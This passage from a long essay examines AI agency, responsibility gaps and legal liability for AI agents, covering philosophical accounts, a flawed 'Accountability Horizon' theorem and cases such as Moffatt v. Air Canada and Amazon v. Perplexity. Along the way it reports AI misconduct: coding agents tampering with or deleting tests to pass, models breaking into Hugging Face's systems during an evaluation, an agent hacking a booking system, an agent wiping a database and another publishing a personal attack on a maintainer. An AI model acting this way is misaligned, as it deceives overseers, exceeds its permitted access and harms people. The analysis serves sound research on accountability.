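| Obligation (accountability) | Having a duty to act, which the agent or others can invoke | Owing the programmer a report of the fault | 1 of 6 |

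The exception in both rows is Cristiano Castelfranchi, a researcher on systems of several interacting agents. His agents had to anticipate one another's behaviour, and an agent that benefited from another's action could owe a favour in return. The other five definitions, including the one in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, treated agency as a property of the individual and left out accountability. AI researchers knew of an alternative. In a popular introduction of 1997, Jeffrey Bradshaw distinguished "descriptive" approaches, which list an agent's attributes, from an "ascriptive" approach, on which one person's intelligent agent may not be an agent to someone else. He thought many researchers found descriptive approaches more acceptable.

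Timaite and Castelle conclude that the 1990s notion of agency was incoherent if accountability is fundamental to the concept. The grid shows that some influential definitions omitted accountability, but not that they should have included it. An engineer can adequately define a car without mentioning driving licences. The grid also covers only six definitions, chosen as exemplary, so it cannot show how common the omission was. The evidence on autonomy is more damaging, because researchers disagreed about a term they used themselves. Russell and Norvig called a system autonomous if it could succeed in varied environments, whoever had set its goal. The roboticist Tim Smithers required that the system steer itself in ways that kept evolving and that an observer therefore could not predict.

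Timaite and Castelle discuss recent work but don't score it on the grid. In an early paper on "language agents" from 2021, Zachary Kenton and colleagues traced harmful behaviour to designers who had specified the wrong thing. This kept humans accountable but left unclear what made the model an agent. In 2023, Alan Chan and colleagues wrote of systems with "increasing agency", and OpenAI used the word "agenticness" in a white paper for a property that could be helpful to society. Timaite and Castelle reject this way of describing agency. They follow the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that agency is not a measurable quantity, and they would object to Dung's dimensions for the same reason.

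Timaite and Castelle are equally critical of experiments on deception by language models. In some of these, researchers tell a model that it wants to achieve something that involves deceiving somebody, and then report that it deceives. They argue that such researchers have treated the model as an agent with duties and entitlements before the experiment begins, and compare them to Azande witch doctors, who use divination to find the hidden agent behind a misfortune. This is a reasonable objection to experiments that put the goal into the instructions, but it does not apply to the impossible programming tasks of Zhong and colleagues, where the agents that cheated did so against their instructions.

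The political part of the argument is that companies benefit from talk of increasing agency. If a vendor has persuaded the public that its product makes its own decisions, then after a disaster it can blame an opaque neural network instead of its own engineers. Timaite and Castelle fear "agency washing", in which firms avoid liability for their products' actions, particularly if AI agents were to become legal persons. Bariach (2026), in *Why AI Doesn’t Need A ‘Mind’ To Matter*, concedes that attributing agency to a system can obscure the human decisions behind it. But the argument about incentives shows only that firms might benefit from this language. The language could also backfire, because a firm that advertises an agent as able to work unsupervised has more or less admitted that it expected customers to leave the agent unsupervised. Experiments would need to test whether people then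 blame the firm less.

### Giving and asking for reasons

*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) bases a different argument for the relational view on Robert Brandom's inferentialism, a theory in the philosophy of language that explains the meaning of statements by their role in giving and asking for reasons. For Brandom, asserting something means undertaking a commitment. Suppose a human contractor tells a client, "The program is fixed." The contractor is now committed to what follows from this, for instance that the program will run tomorrow, and the client may ask what entitles the contractor to make the claim. If the contractor gives no good answer, the client can withdraw that entitlement and rely less on the contractor's word. Brandom calls this mutual tracking of commitments and entitlements "scorekeeping".

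A coding agent can output the same sentence. The client can check it, reject it or act on it, so the sentence enters the practice as a possible move. But according to Fenoglio, only the humans keep track of who is committed to what. If the sentence is false, the mistake is not the model's, because the model has made no commitment. The people who deployed the model or relied on it bear the consequences. Fenoglio argues that greater ability would not change this, because "no behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion". On this view, having a commitment means holding a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you.

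Fenoglio applies this to the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. Fenoglio accepts that software can act beyond human supervision, but calls what happened "unsupervised execution, not autonomy", because humans had set the objective and configured the permissions, and human institutions detected the breach and answered for it. On this view, OpenAI temporarily lost control of the agents but remained accountable for what they did.

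The argument separates control from accountability well, but it establishes less than it appears to. Fenoglio says that the asymmetry between humans and models is structural rather than a temporary limitation of the technology, but leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a position in the practice. If they could, models lack standing partly because nobody has given them any. Ability might matter after all, since it would make little sense to give standing to something that could not keep track of its own commitments. And even a model with no standing as a giver of reasons may still pursue goals, just as most people would say that a fox hunts even though nobody has ever asked it to justify itself.

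### Can a community be wrong about what is an agent?

If an agent is whatever a community treats as one, it is hard to see how the community could be mistaken about which things are agents. Timaite and Castelle come close to accepting this. They write that language models are agents by the standards of their theory, but only for the researchers who ascribe the relevant qualities to them. Yet they also call property-like agency fictitious and plainly regard those researchers as confused. Mühlhoff's position in *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* (2025) is similar. Mühlhoff recommends viewing AI systems as networks of people, data and business interests because this opens up criticism, and denies favouring the view because it is truer. On this approach, critics should ask whose interests are served by belief in an AI system's agency, and there is no point in dismissing the belief as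 flawed. But Mühlhoff adds in passing that the belief is metaphysically wrong, which is a claim about what AI systems are like.

Relational theorists can allow for some mistakes about what counts as an agent. Similarly, a banknote has value only while people accept it, but a forged note is still a forgery because it breaks the community's own rules. A similar case arose on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents only that opened in early 2026. Bariach recounts that observers were fascinated by agents that seemed to debate their own existence. The site could not check whether an account belonged to an agent or to a human with a script. A *Wired* journalist posed as an agent there, and the journalist's most successful post was about an agent's fear of death. Readers who took the journalist for an AI agent were wrong by their own criteria.

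If agency is only a matter of recognition, it is harder to explain how a community's criteria for recognizing agents could themselves be bad. For centuries, English common law denied married women the power to make contracts in their own names. The women lost an important status, but they could deliberate and decide as well as their husbands could. Part of the injustice was that the law ignored these abilities. A recognition theory cannot account for this unless it brings the abilities back under another name.

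Communities can also err by treating something as an agent when it isn't one. Villagers who bring offerings to a volcano expect it to respond, but the offerings don't affect whether it erupts. The villagers may have given the volcano a real social role, with priests and festivals, but their predictions still fail. It seems that a community can create a status by granting it and still be wrong about what the thing with that status will do.

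### Why one system surprises people and another does not

Differences between AI systems raise a related problem. In the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, the option to flag a task for a human helped GPT-5 much more than Claude Opus 4.1. Weber and Suchman's approach fits part of this result. GPT-5's conduct changed when the researchers changed the arrangement of humans and software, so studying the model alone would miss an important cause. But both models had the same option, and neither the licences people had granted them nor the words people used for them explain why they responded so differently. The explanation must lie at least partly in the models and how their developers trained them.

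Latour could reply that the models are parts of the network and that he recommended tracing their effects. That is fair, but tracing effects after the fact does not help a firm choose between two models. The firm needs to know how each model tends to behave when it meets an obstacle, including in situations nobody has set up yet. Bariach calls these tendencies behavioural dispositions and argues that they matter whether or not anything like a mind produces them. Chai and Railton similarly think that managing the risks of AI agents requires a preliminary understanding of what an agent is.

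The grid in Timaite and Castelle's own study suggests the same thing. Control, composition and anticipation are abilities, even when people and machines exercise them together. A researcher could test whether a coding agent anticipates a programmer's objection without asking anyone whether the system counts as an agent. Timaite and Castelle's stronger claim, that agency is not a locatable property, fits only the accountability half of the grid.

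### Agents that nobody notices

Timaite and Castelle worry that people see agency where there is none, whereas Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, worries that people overlook it where it exists. His example is a recommender system, the software that picks the next video on a platform such as YouTube. Engineers have trained it to maximise the time users spend watching. It pursues this goal consistently and adapts to each user, but it has no body, acts only when a user opens the app, and does not reflect on its aims.

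According to Crook, people recognise agents quickly and unconsciously, from cues such as a body, self-initiated movement and coherent behaviour over time. These cues miss some of what makes an agent hard to deal with. A runner who meets a growling dog slows down or takes another path, but a recommender system gives no such warning, even though its ability to learn and adapt can make it harder to handle than the dog. Crook calls a system adversarial to a person if it behaves as though maximising a score that depends on the person acting against their own considered goals, such as health or a career, whether or not anyone intended this. A recommender system may be adversarial in this sense to someone who meant to sleep at eleven and is still watching at one, without that person noticing.

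For this to explain digital addiction, Crook says, users must suffer harm by acting against their own goals, and the system must be adversarial in the sense just given. The harm must also depend on the system's agent-like abilities and on the users' failure to recognise it as an agent. Hasan and colleagues provided some evidence for the software's role in 2018, when they found that recommender systems contributed to excessive use of video sites. Crook admits that support for the part about recognition is only suggestive. It comes from studies in which people responded differently to a system depending on how researchers described it. Those studies did not test whether recognising an agent helps anyone to stop watching, and it may not, since plenty of people carry on scrolling even though they know that an app is trying to keep their attention.

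If further research confirms the idea, Crook would consider laws requiring companies to tell users that they are dealing with a partly agent-like system. Timaite and Castelle might see this as free publicity for the company's claims. Exaggerating a system's agency shifts blame from the firm to the machine. But a firm can also shift blame to the user by denying that the system has agency. It can say that the software is only a tool that shows people what they like, so they chose to keep watching.

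Crook's worry about an unnoticed agent is hard to state on a purely relational account, because if no one treats the recommender as an agent, it isn't one. Mühlhoff could restate the worry as one about a business that profits from attention, which better identifies who should answer for the harm. Crook's version is more useful to the person watching the videos, who needs to know that the recommender adapts to what they do.

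### Abilities and licences

The two families of accounts conflict only when taken to an extreme, either the claim that agency is nothing more than attribution or the claim that a system's abilities alone determine who must answer for it. Otherwise they are often compatible. Bryson (2026), in *Limits of Autonomy*, defines an agent as any vector of change, as in "chemical agent", and a moral agent as something that a society considers responsible for its actions. A solvent can therefore be an agent without being a moral agent. Anthropologists have often combined the two ideas. Vorhölter's (2024) encyclopedia entry on agency gives their usual definition as the "socio-culturally mediated capacity to act", which makes agency a capacity that depends on social surroundings.

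Anicker and colleagues' word "licence" implies the same division of labour. A driving test measures an ability, and the licence adds permission to drive, together with duties and the possibility of losing that permission. Timaite and Castelle note that California has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to operate, in a scheme that also involves insurance. Granting or revoking a permit does not change how well a car drives, but the officials who make that decision need to know how well it drives, and they can learn that only by studying the car and the conditions in which it operates.

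## Can an AI system cause harm for which nobody is responsible?

Revoking a self-driving car's permit may prevent further accidents, but it does not settle who is responsible for one that has already happened. When an ordinary car crashes, the driver is usually responsible, or the manufacturer if the brakes were faulty. Some philosophers argue that machines that learn can cause harm for which everyone involved has a good excuse, and that nobody could sensibly blame the machine itself.

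### The argument for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with how people normally assign responsibility for machines. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the user is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected that. In both cases, responsibility goes to whoever had control. Users gain control over a device by learning what it will do, either from a manual or, in the case of candles, from common knowledge.

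Matthias then imagined a vehicle on Mars that learns to avoid difficult ground. It stores a video image of each stretch of terrain with an estimate of how hard it is to cross, and avoids similar-looking ground in future. Then it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and free of mistakes, and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered after landing. Matthias thought it would be unjust to hold people responsible for machine actions they had so little control over.

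Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about weapons. In the central example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge. Sparrow considered holding the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine responsible, and found none of these options satisfactory.

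The argument common to both papers has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and knew, or could have known, the relevant facts.
2. Some learning machines act in ways that neither their makers nor their users can control or predict.
3. These machines cannot bear responsibility themselves.
4. Therefore, these machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible.

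Sparrow added that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, since killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin. Using weapons that typically leave nobody responsible would therefore be wrong. Human approval of every attack would avoid the problem, but Sparrow expected humans to lose this role as battles became faster. Experienced users of coding agents often switch off step-by-step approval too, even though they work under less pressure.

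Matthias supported the claim about lost control with a short history of programming. Someone who writes every line of a program can find and correct any error in it. A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers that nobody can read directly, so its makers have to infer its behaviour from tests. A system that keeps learning in use, such as a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower, does so by trial and error, so it must make some errors. If the lift strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, that error may be part of how it improves.

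Today's coding agents only partly fit this description. Their parameters normally stay fixed during use, though training has already given them behaviour that nobody wrote, and they act on files their developers have never seen. The claim about lost knowledge is weaker. Zhong and colleagues have measured how often agents cheat on impossible tests, and anyone who deploys an agent can read the results, even if nobody could have predicted that it would delete a particular test file. Matthias dismissed statistical knowledge because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly does not rule out errors, but people are often responsible for risks they know only statistically. Drunk drivers, for example, cannot predict whom they will hit, or whether they will hit anyone. The argument is therefore most convincing for harms of a kind that nobody had reason to expect.

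### Four gaps and many hands

Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that there are at least four gaps, with different causes, and that Matthias described only the gap in culpability.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame because of what they intended, knew or controlled | An avoidable road crash that no individual could predict or prevent |
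| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to one another | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with AI |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to a public forum | A government agency that bases decisions on a private company's system |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | A manager who considers only the technical benefits of a product |

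Gaps in responsibility can arise without machine learning. In many public agencies, caseworkers who met citizens in person used to have considerable discretion. Digital systems have moved much of it to programmers and data analysts, whose work outsiders rarely see. A citizen who loses a benefit because of an error in the data may be unable to find anyone who can explain the decision, even if the software follows fixed rules.

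Large organisations also had gaps in culpability long before AI. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, because so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996 and listed three further barriers to accountability, summarised in *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026). People treat software errors ("bugs") as mishaps that are nobody's fault, they shift blame to a convenient target, and owners profit from a system while disclaiming responsibility for its harms.

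All four barriers could arise after an agent wipes a company's database. The developer trained the model, the deployer wrote its standing instructions, the operator switched off the approval step, and someone else never tested the backups. The vendor calls the deletion a bug and points to its terms of service, and the company tells its customers that the AI did it. Several people may each be partly to blame, and the difficulty is finding them and dividing the blame. In Matthias's cases, by contrast, even a complete investigation would find nobody at fault.

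### Replies to the argument

Some critics deny that makers and users lose the relevant kind of control. Sparrow held that the more autonomous a machine is, the less anyone else is responsible for what it does. A fully autonomous agent, in Sparrow's sense, acts on ends that it has in some way chosen. A blog post from the Frankfurt School, a German business school, replies that machines decide only how to carry out tasks that people give them. In its example, a man uses his dog to do something harmful. The dog chooses the means, but the man is still responsible. Johannes Himmelreich argued similarly in 2019 that military commanders can have control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm.

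This reply is convincing when the harm is part of the task, but a programmer who asks for a repair has not asked the agent to delete the tests. If someone sends a placid dog to fetch the newspaper and it bites a neighbour, the owner's responsibility depends mostly on what the owner knew about the dog. Much of the dispute therefore shifts from whether people controlled the system to what they knew about it. On that question, the published experiments on coding agents count against a responsibility gap.

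Daniel Tigard instead rejected the idea that control and knowledge set the limits of responsibility. He argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap, because holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) describes his alternative as corrective and forward-looking. For instance, a company might accept a duty to repair the damage and prevent it from happening again, even if the company was not at fault. That is a real form of responsibility, but the victim still would not know whether anyone deserves blame.

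Others accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that they are a serious problem. Peter Königs questioned in 2022 how much the gaps matter, and Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, argued that responsibility is not the crucial moral question about autonomous weapons. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's account of Simpson and Müller's position, society accepts that a bridge can collapse even though its engineers took every reasonable precaution, and it should accept AI on similar terms if AI reduces the total risk, keeps the risk to each person low, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible.

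Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this nearly assumes what is in dispute. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but the debate about AI is partly about whether anyone can set such a standard for systems that behave unpredictably. For coding agents, at least, a standard is starting to look possible. It could include backups, restricted permissions and a channel for reporting faulty tests, which greatly reduced tampering in Gomez's experiment. As such precautions become well known, people will have less excuse for neglecting them.

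### Responsibility as something that people assign

Other critics question the premise that a machine cannot bear responsibility. Defenders of that premise usually say that machines lack something essential. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, for example, argues that robots cannot have the autonomy that responsibility requires because they are products of engineering. Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, replies that legal responsibility requires no such property. Waltermann draws on the view, which the legal theorist Jaap Hage also defends, that law is a social construct. Lawmakers can therefore assign responsibility to an entity whether or not it is a "real" agent, and Waltermann doubts that anything is a real agent in the required sense.

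The doubt applies to humans too. Suppose a nurse gives the wrong drug after misreading a label at the end of a double shift. If we consider every fact about the nurse, including the exhaustion and the state of the nurse's brain, either these facts made the mistake inevitable or it was partly a matter of chance. Either way, the mistake does not seem to have been up to the nurse. When people say that the nurse could have read the label correctly, they are leaving out some of these facts. Which facts they leave out depends on social practice, so the nurse's responsibility does too. If so, we should decide whether to hold machines responsible by asking whether doing so would have good effects, such as better conduct in future.

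We have reasons for ignoring the nurse's momentary inattention, including that most nurses who try can read a label and that the prospect of criticism makes them try harder. This reasoning applies to an AI agent only if it responds to criticism in a similar way. Some agents follow written rules, but an agent whose parameters stay fixed during use will not usually learn from a penalty imposed after the harm unless someone retrains it or records the lesson in its notes.

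The argument has more practical force when applied to people and companies. If responsibility is something a society assigns, a legislature can assign it to the owner of a learning machine without showing that the owner controlled or foresaw what the machine did. Such a law could ensure that someone pays for the harm, but it could not make the owner blameworthy, at least if Matthias is right that blame without control is unjust.

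### A theorem about accountability

Tibebu and Shemtaga try to prove mathematically that responsibility gaps are sometimes unavoidable. They argue against what they call the Localisability Assumption, which holds that for every consequential outcome, at least one identifiable agent was involved enough in causing it, and knew enough, to bear meaningful responsibility. They claim that every accountability framework in history has rested on this assumption.

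The model describes a "human-agent collective", which consists of people and AI agents, a map of who influences whom, and equations for how each member acts and what results. Two of the model's measures of autonomy matter for the theorem. Executive autonomy is the probability that an AI agent does something its human supervisor would not approve. Epistemic autonomy is the share of uncertainty about the agent's beliefs that remains once one knows the supervisor's beliefs. Both run from 0 to 1, and their product is the agent's compound autonomy.

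The members divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares, and a legitimate division must satisfy four conditions:

- **Attributability.** Only members who had a causal effect on the outcome receive a share.
- **Foreseeability bound.** Nobody's share exceeds the probability that the outcome had, given what that member did and knew.
- **Non-vacuity.** At least one member's share is above some minimum.
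- **Completeness.** The shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies where influence runs in a loop through at least one human and one AI agent, as when a doctor corrects a system that then adjusts its advice. Let *n* be the number of members in the smallest such loop, and Λ the lowest compound autonomy among the AI agents in these loops. If Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n* and some technical assumptions hold, then by the theorem no division satisfies all four conditions. Tibebu and Shemtaga call this threshold the Accountability Horizon.

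The proof uses outcomes that depend only on the members of the loop, so only they can receive shares of responsibility. Each member has to predict what autonomous agents will do, which supposedly limits their foresight, and therefore their share, to 1 − Λ. The shares of all *n* members then add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). If that number is below 1, some responsibility is left that nobody can take.

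In the paper's clinical example, a diagnostic model, a treatment recommender and a physician form a loop of three, so the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667. The diagnostic model has an executive autonomy of 0.30 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.85, which multiply to a compound autonomy of 0.255. The recommender's is 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175. The lower figure, Λ, limits each member's share of responsibility to 1 − 0.175 = 0.825. The three limits add up to 2.475, well over the required 1, so the theorem does not rule out assigning all the responsibility. In a hypothetical trading system with a loop of three and a Λ of 0.700, each member can take at most 0.3. Together they can take only 0.9 of the responsibility, so a tenth of it belongs to nobody.

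The formula implies that responsibility becomes easier to allocate as more members join a loop. This is odd, because the problem of many hands suggests that it should become harder. The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two, such as a programmer and a coding agent responding to each other, and 0.9 for a loop of ten.

The step that limits everyone's foresight to 1 − Λ is also flawed. An appendix derives a bound that includes the outcome's ordinary probability, but the main proof omits this term. Suppose the trading system makes a small loss on 95 days out of 100. A compliance officer could then predict a loss with 95 per cent confidence without being able to predict a single trade. The officer's share could be far above 0.3, and there might be no gap.

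Rare harms cause the opposite problem, because the model equates foreseeability with probability. Suppose that, given what the physician and the two clinical systems knew, a patient had a 1 in 100 chance of dying. The three members' shares of responsibility could then add up to no more than 0.03, even though the system is far below the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result only by assuming that, below the threshold, the members' foresight adds up to at least 1. By the same measure, someone who speeds past a school would bear almost no responsibility for hitting a child, since the chance of it on any given day was tiny. People ordinarily call a harm foreseeable if a careful person would have guarded against it. Tests on 3,000 computer-generated collectives don't resolve this problem because, as Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge, the tests check only the model's internal consistency.

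Even if the theorem were repaired, institutions could still assign responsibility by rule. Suppose a hospital must answer for every patient its clinical system harms, whether or not anyone there could have foreseen the harm. The hospital then bears all the responsibility. This violates the foreseeability bound, and perhaps attributability, but keeps the other two conditions. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that, above the threshold, an organisation can still allocate all responsibility by designating a human overseer, if it gives up the foreseeability bound and attributability. They also accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome.

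The result therefore holds at most for dividing responsibility among individuals according to what each caused and could foresee, not for accountability in general. There is more reason to keep those conditions when the aim is to blame the hospital's director than when it is to ensure that somebody explains the death and pays the family. The model also begins after somebody has assembled the collective, so it leaves out the hospital's decision to install the system, for which the hospital may well be responsible in the ordinary way.

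### Is AI unaccountable by its constitution?

Nguyen and colleagues reach a similarly strong conclusion without mathematics. They argue that some failures of accountability are "constitutive", an idea they take from the philosopher John Searle, whereas much of the earlier research treated such failures as obstacles that better standards or audits could remove. Being a company director is a status that exists only because of an institution's rules, so expertise alone can't make someone a director. Being accountable is also a status, which institutions give to those they expect to be capable of the role. If nobody in an arrangement of people, systems and institutions can fill that role, there is nobody to hold accountable.

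On one view, an AI agent cannot be held responsible for harm because it has no legal standing, does not understand consequences and cannot suffer them. The people around it may not be responsible either. Responsibility may be spread along a chain of suppliers, agents may create further agents faster than anyone can trace them, or the person formally in charge may have no power to stop the system. Nguyen and colleagues identified 20 such conditions from 15 papers and interviews with 27 AI professionals, and found that the conditions reinforce one another. For instance, commercial secrecy makes a system harder to understand and therefore harder to supervise.

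They tested the list on OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, and detected 17 of the 20 conditions. Their main evidence was an incident from February 2026. A volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected a change that an OpenClaw agent had proposed. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on the volunteer. It had accounts on several sites under an identity that seemed human, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. It posted an apology but immediately went on submitting changes to other projects.

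The count of 17 does not measure how serious each condition is. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that they chose an unusually autonomous system. More importantly, they say that accountability is unachievable "regardless of effort" only as long as the arrangement stays the same. New rules or incentives could in principle change most of their conditions, including unclear laws and the pursuit of profit. The only thing they consider truly impossible is conferring the role on something that lacks the necessary capacities, as when people expect an AI system to feel remorse or experience punishment. But the volunteer did not need the software to feel remorse, because a person was running the agent and the immediate difficulty was to find out who.

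### Blame, accountability and compensation

Blame and accountability can exist without each other. If the anonymous operator was careless, they deserved blame from the start, but nobody could find them to demand an explanation. The hospital may be in the opposite position, like the careful company that lost its customers' bookings, and have to answer for a harm that is nobody's fault. To do so, it needs someone with access to the facts and the authority to change things, but that person need not have foreseen the patient's death.

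Compensation requires even less. Matthias notes that societies use insurance and taxation to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest making people liable regardless of fault where an AI system cannot answer for itself. Either approach could compensate the patient's family without identifying a culprit or explaining the death. But payment is a poor substitute for the rest. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can always avoid blame have less reason to prevent harm. A fund that paid every victim without investigating what went wrong would give the hospital and its suppliers little reason to make the system safer.

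## Who answers in law for what an AI agent does?

Courts have several ways to make someone pay for a harm, most of which predate computers. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a small case that would test them. A user in Australia asked an AI agent to get a place in a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. That person cannot sue the agent, because AI systems are not legal persons (a later section considers whether they should be). The possible defendants are the user, the company that deployed the agent, the company that developed the model, and perhaps the gym.

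The table lists the main grounds on which one of them might be liable, broadly as they stand in US law.

| Ground | What the claimant or prosecutor must prove | Difficulty in the fitness-class case |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's liability | An employee committed a civil wrong at work | The agent is not an employee and has no legal duties |
| Product liability | A defect in a product caused the harm | Software may not be a product, and nobody suffered injury or damage to property |
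| Negligence | The defendant took too little care and so caused foreseeable harm | Few people would expect a booking request to end in hacking |
| Strict liability | The harm came from something that the law classes as especially dangerous | Booking a fitness class is not dangerous |
| Crime | A person did something forbidden with the required state of mind | The user wanted a place in the class, not a break-in |

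### Tools, agents and employees

A principal's authorisation is not enough to make something an agent in law. The *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of US case law, which judges often follow, requires both sides to consent to the relationship, and the agent then owes the principal loyalty. A computer program can neither consent nor owe anything, so the *Restatement* classes programs as instruments of the people who use them.

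People can still make contracts through such instruments. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which allows two programs to form a binding contract without any human seeing the terms. If a purchasing manager ignores a spending limit, the company can sometimes refuse the order because the manager had no authority to place it. But a user whose shopping agent orders forty kettles instead of four can't make that argument, because the agent is legally a tool and has no authority to exceed. The user would have to rely on ordinary rules about mistakes, which may help if the seller must have noticed the error.

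Employers are liable for wrongs that their staff commit in the course of their work, even if they chose and supervised the staff carefully. Extending this rule to AI agents would give victims a simple claim against the company using the agent. But LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a tort, a civil wrong such as trespass or negligence. Software has no legal duties to breach, so it cannot commit a tort for which the company would be liable. LawAI gives this as one reason AI agents should have legal duties of their own.

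A company might currently reduce its legal exposure by replacing an employee with software that makes the same mistakes. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders object to this in The Guardian's *AI and Liability* (2026), an essay about a German ruling that made Google liable for errors in its AI-generated search summaries. Willison (2026) quotes their argument that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, because businesses would otherwise have a reason to prefer AI doctors and lawyers to human ones. They accept that this might make some of these services unprofitable.

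### Defects, carelessness and dangerous activities

US courts developed product liability for things like cars and lawnmowers, and they have often treated software as a service rather than a product. Even if a court accepts that an agent is a product, the claimant has to show what was wrong with it. An agent that does harm in one run out of ten thousand may have no faulty line of code.

Much of the debate about AI is therefore about negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less care than a reasonable company would have taken. Under strict liability, it pays even if it did everything right, just as a tiger's keeper has to pay for its attacks however strong the cage was. According to Hashim, in *The AI slowdown is coming*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants rules for AI companies like those for keepers of wild animals.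 The economic reason, which Weil gave in an earlier interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), is that training and deploying advanced AI puts third parties at risk who have no contract with the developer through which they could demand more safety or a payment for bearing the risk. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, wants to put advanced AI in the legal category that traditionally covers activities such as blasting.

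Strict liability also affects decisions that a negligence trial rarely examines. A court can judge whether a company should have added another safeguard, but it is much harder to judge whether the company should have trained the model at all, or run it a hundred times instead of ten thousand. A company that has to pay for all the resulting harm has a reason to consider those questions itself.

But Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. Most AI agents also resemble dogs more than tigers, because they are common and usually harmless. Under the traditional common-law rule, dog owners are strictly liable only if they knew their dog was dangerous. A similar rule for AI would make a developer's test results important evidence, but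 would also give developers a reason to test less.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes adapting negligence law. Courts would let people recover for financial or emotional harm when a model acts much like a human committing a serious wrong. They would also borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability, which lets a court infer a fault from the way something failed. For example, Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably conclude that something was wrong with it without looking at the underlying data.

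### "The AI did it"

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known attempt to blame the software, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved passenger that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument and, as Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* explains, held the company responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. The tribunal based its decision on the airline's own negligence, so it did not have to treat the chatbot as an employee. The passenger received only about 800 Canadian dollars, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but lawyers now treat the case as a landmark.

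California has made a similar answer into a general rule. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. As Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes, defendants may still argue that their conduct did not lead to the injury, or that others share responsibility. They may also argue that the harm was unforeseeable. When an AI agent finds its own way to a goal, that argument may be nearly as useful to a defendant as the one the law rules out.

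In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability after he applied unsuccessfully for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used its recruitment platform. US discrimination law covers an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the work of rejecting candidates to it. "Agent" here is the legal term and refers to Workday, not to its software. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

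In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the parties disagreed about who had acted. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon through the customer's own account. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court granted an injunction to keep the assistant out, but the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted it on 4 August. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the judges described the assistant as "a tool, not a person" and concluded that it was the customer who had accessed Amazon's computers.

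The judges looked closely at how the assistant worked. It took screenshots on the customer's computer and sent them to Perplexity, whose servers returned instructions for the next step. Only the customer's computer communicated with Amazon. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the outcome might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one that contacts the website directly from the company's servers.

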